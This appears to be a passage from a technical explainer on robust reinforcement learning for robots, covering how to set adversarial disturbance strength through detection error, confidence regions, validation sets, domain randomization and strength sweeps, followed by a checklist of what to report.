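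The same λ can correspond to very different error rates. QuantEcon compares two models of American consumption over 235 quarters. Shocks to consumption are permanent in the first model and fade in the second. A λ of about 6 gives an error rate of 10% in the first model and about 40% in the second. The second model reaches 10% only when λ falls to about 1.2. Anderson and colleagues conclude that λ should change with the environment if it represents doubt about the model. If it represents aversion to risk, it should presumably stay fixed. The two readings give the same policy in any one environment, so they differ only when the designer moves to another robot or task.

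Choosing the disturbance strength by detection error or by confidence region gives similar results if the nominal model was fitted to the data. A shift of 0.2 standard deviations has a KL divergence of 0.02 per step, almost the same as the radius of a 95% confidence region for 100 observations, which is 0.019. A model on the edge of a 95% region has a detection error of about 16% at any sample size.

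### Objections to detection errors

Anderson and colleagues describe their test as deliberately too simple. It compares two models that are equally likely beforehand and forces a choice after a fixed amount of data. They also say that detection is only one way to discipline robustness and that other consequences, such as losses of utility, would be interesting to study. Leaving out those consequences is a serious gap for robots, because two disturbances may be equally hard to detect even though one makes the robot stumble and the other breaks its leg. A penalized adversary takes the damage into account when it chooses a disturbance, but the error rate used to set λ doesn't depend on it.

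Robots also collect data much faster than economies do. Anderson and colleagues' 200 quarters of data span 50 years, while Hopper takes 450,000 steps in an hour. At a 10% error rate, that many steps leaves room for a shift of only 0.004 standard deviations, which is almost no robustness. But if the whole hour was recorded on one dry floor, the data give no information about a wet one. The method suits errors that were present when the data were recorded, and it gives no limit for conditions that arise later.

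Anderson and colleagues' decision maker also never improves the model, because collecting enough data would take too long at the rate they discount the future. A robot that gathers data quickly could identify the disturbance and adapt to it instead of preparing for the worst case. Schott and colleagues note in their survey that recurrent policies, which have memory, can detect changes in the dynamics.

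Finally, the test needs noise to hide the disturbance. In a deterministic simulator with exact readings, a single step exposes any change, so the error rate is zero and the method allows no disturbance.

### When the simulator is wrong

More simulated data shrinks the confidence region but doesn't correct errors in the simulator. A million simulated steps give a radius of about 0.000002 around the simulator's behavior, even if that behavior is inaccurate.

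Suppose a simulator has a slip probability of 1%, and the robot then slips 5 times in 100 steps on the real floor. The data-based region runs from 1.8% to 10.4%, which excludes the simulator's 1%. If the designer keeps the simulator as the nominal model, the adversary needs a KL radius of 0.15 to reach the region's upper end. More real data at the same slip rate would lower that radius toward 0.041, the divergence between 5% and 1%, but not below it.

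The detection method goes wrong if the designer applies it around this simulator without looking at the real record. At a 10% error rate and 100 observations, it allows slip probabilities up to 5%. On the ten-step bridge without a detour, the result depends on which number the designer uses:

| Source of the limit | Largest slip probability | Value of crossing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, around the simulator | 5% | 2 | cross |
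| Confidence region from real data | 10.4% | −3.3 | stay put |
| Detection, around the real data | 12% | −4.4 | stay put |

With 400 observations, the detection limit around the simulator falls below 3%, but the actual minimum strength hasn't changed. The designer should therefore refit the nominal model to real data first, or treat the gap between simulator and data as a separate allowance that doesn't shrink with more observations.

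### Held-out environments

A designer can also tune the disturbance strength, as *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* does. Vinitsky and colleagues borrow the split between training, validation and test data from supervised learning. They choose settings by average return on their validation robots and test the result on the eight held-out combinations.

The separate test set matters because the highest score in a comparison is partly due to luck. If ten settings are equally good and each measurement has a standard error of 100 points, the highest score overstates that setting's true performance by about 150 points on average.

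The main objection to this procedure is that it uses knowledge of the test conditions. Vinitsky and colleagues build their test robots by applying the highest and lowest friction from the validation range to different combinations of body parts, so the chosen settings already suit friction errors of about the size found in the test. Hopper's two gaits show how much can depend on the validation range, for example when the designer tests both on pushes spread evenly over a range.

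| Validation pushes | Fast gait, average return | Careful gait, average return | Choice by average | Choice by worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 newtons | 75 | 65 | fast | careful |
| 0 to 10 newtons | 50 | 60 | careful | careful |

Training against an adversary limited to 3 newtons produces the fast gait, and training against one limited to 5 newtons produces the careful gait. The designer compares the two gaits on the validation range, so choosing that range in effect chooses the adversary's budget. With the smaller range, the choice of budget also depends on whether the designer scores policies by their average or worst-case performance.

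This is less damaging than it sounds, because every method for choosing a budget needs information about deployment, and a validation set at least makes that information explicit. The split can't measure robustness to errors that nobody anticipated. To test for that, the test set should include a kind of change that wasn't used for tuning. For example, a designer who tunes on mass and friction could test on weaker motors or a delay in the control loop.

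### Tuning domain randomization instead

A designer who already has a range of masses and frictions for validation can train on it directly with domain randomization. In Vinitsky and colleagues' experiments, this worked well on Hopper and Ant, but on HalfCheetah it did worse than ordinary training, even on the range used for training.

Vinitsky and colleagues found that the HalfCheetah policy had become much better on slippery floors but much worse on average. They blame the training range of 0.1 to 0.9 times the normal friction. With a range of 0.5 to 1.5, domain randomization became the most robust method. The first range also leaves out the normal friction of 1, so the policy never trained on the nominal robot. The range can't be the whole explanation, since Ant used the same one without trouble. The test floors also seem to have changed with the training range, so part of the improvement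 with the second range may come from easier tests. Vinitsky and colleagues also partly blame optimization difficulties, because the policy did badly on the conditions it trained on.

Vinitsky and colleagues conclude that domain randomization needs careful tuning and that their adversarial method, RAP, does not. The HalfCheetah result supports the claim about domain randomization. The claim about RAP is too strong, because RAP also requires choosing a cap on the adversary's action, set to 0.25, and the number of adversaries, which made a large difference on Hopper. They also chose RAP's training settings on the validation set.

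Adversarial training requires choosing fewer numbers when many parameters are uncertain. Randomizing ten parameters takes twenty range limits, while RAP still has one cap. But an engineer can set a friction range by measuring ten floors, whereas no measurement corresponds directly to a cap of 0.25 on a motor command. Domain randomization is therefore easier to set up when only two or three parameters are uncertain and someone can measure them. It also performed best under shifted dynamics among the online methods in Chen and colleagues' 2026 benchmark, which is another reason to try it first.

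### Strength sweeps

In a sweep, the designer trains policies at several strengths and tests each of them over a range of disturbance sizes. For an example, give Hopper a third gait, a crawl that earns 40 points undisturbed and loses half a point per newton. With perfect training, the sweep looks like this:

| Training budget | Gait learned | No push | 5 newtons | 10 newtons | 25 newtons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
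| 2 newtons | fast | 100 | 50 | 0 | −150 |
| 5 newtons | careful | 70 | 60 | 50 | 20 |
| 10 newtons | careful | 70 | 60 | 50 | 20 |
| 25 newtons | crawl | 40 | 37.5 | 35 | 27.5 |

Budgets of 5 and 10 newtons give the same policy, so it doesn't matter which of the two the designer chooses. The crawl does worse than the careful gait for pushes up to 20 newtons and better for stronger ones, which is the pattern conservatism produces. If the policy trained at 25 newtons were worse than another at every test size, including 25, the cause would be failed training rather than conservatism, and a curriculum might help.

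The designer still needs knowledge of deployment to decide which column of a sweep matters, but readers with a different deployment in mind can pick their own column.

The results of a sweep may not carry over to other robots or algorithms. Tessler and colleagues' Hopper setting, for example, did not carry over to the pendulum. A wide plateau, like the one Schott and colleagues found for the kept fraction on HalfCheetah, is good evidence that a method is easy to tune, at least on the robot tested.

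Telling a plateau from noise takes many runs. If returns vary between seeds with a standard deviation of $s$, a difference of $s$ between two strengths reaches two standard errors only with 8 seeds per strength, and a difference of $s/2$ needs 32. Training at five strengths with 8 seeds each takes 40 runs per robot. Each policy should also undergo the frozen-protagonist test, whose attacks take additional compute. Andam and colleagues' thorough version of the test took about 1,400 CPU-hours per method and robot, so applying it to five strengths would take about 7,000.

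### What to report

Someone who wants to judge or reuse a robust policy needs to know how its designer arrived at the strength. A paper should include:

- the cap in physical units and as a share of the robot's own motor strength, or λ together with the reward scale and any normalization
- the source of that number, the conditions used for tuning and how many settings the researchers tried
- the nominal return, next to that of a policy trained without an adversary for the same number of steps
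- the return over a range of disturbance sizes, including some above the training budget
- the lowest return against freshly trained adversaries, with the number and types of adversaries
- results for every seed, or at least their number and spread
- a domain randomization baseline, with its ranges and as many tuning runs as the adversarial method had

Baselines often get less tuning than the method a paper proposes, and the HalfCheetah result shows how much that can matter.
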